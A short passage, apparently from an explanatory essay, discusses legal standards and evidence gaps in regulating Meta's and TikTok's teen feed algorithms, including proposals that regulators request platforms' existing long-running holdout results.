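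How much this matters depends on what a law requires. The New Mexico jury had to decide whether Meta had done harm. The Commission's complaint is partly that Meta failed to examine a risk, which could be true even if the risk turned out to be small. There is little evidence to support a rule telling platforms which target to use, since no published experiment has changed a feed's target for teenagers and followed their health for a year.

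The platforms are best placed to fill that gap, and they control most of the data. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach* concerns researchers' access to that data. A regulator could ask a platform for the results of any long-running holdouts it already keeps, which would require no new experiment on children.
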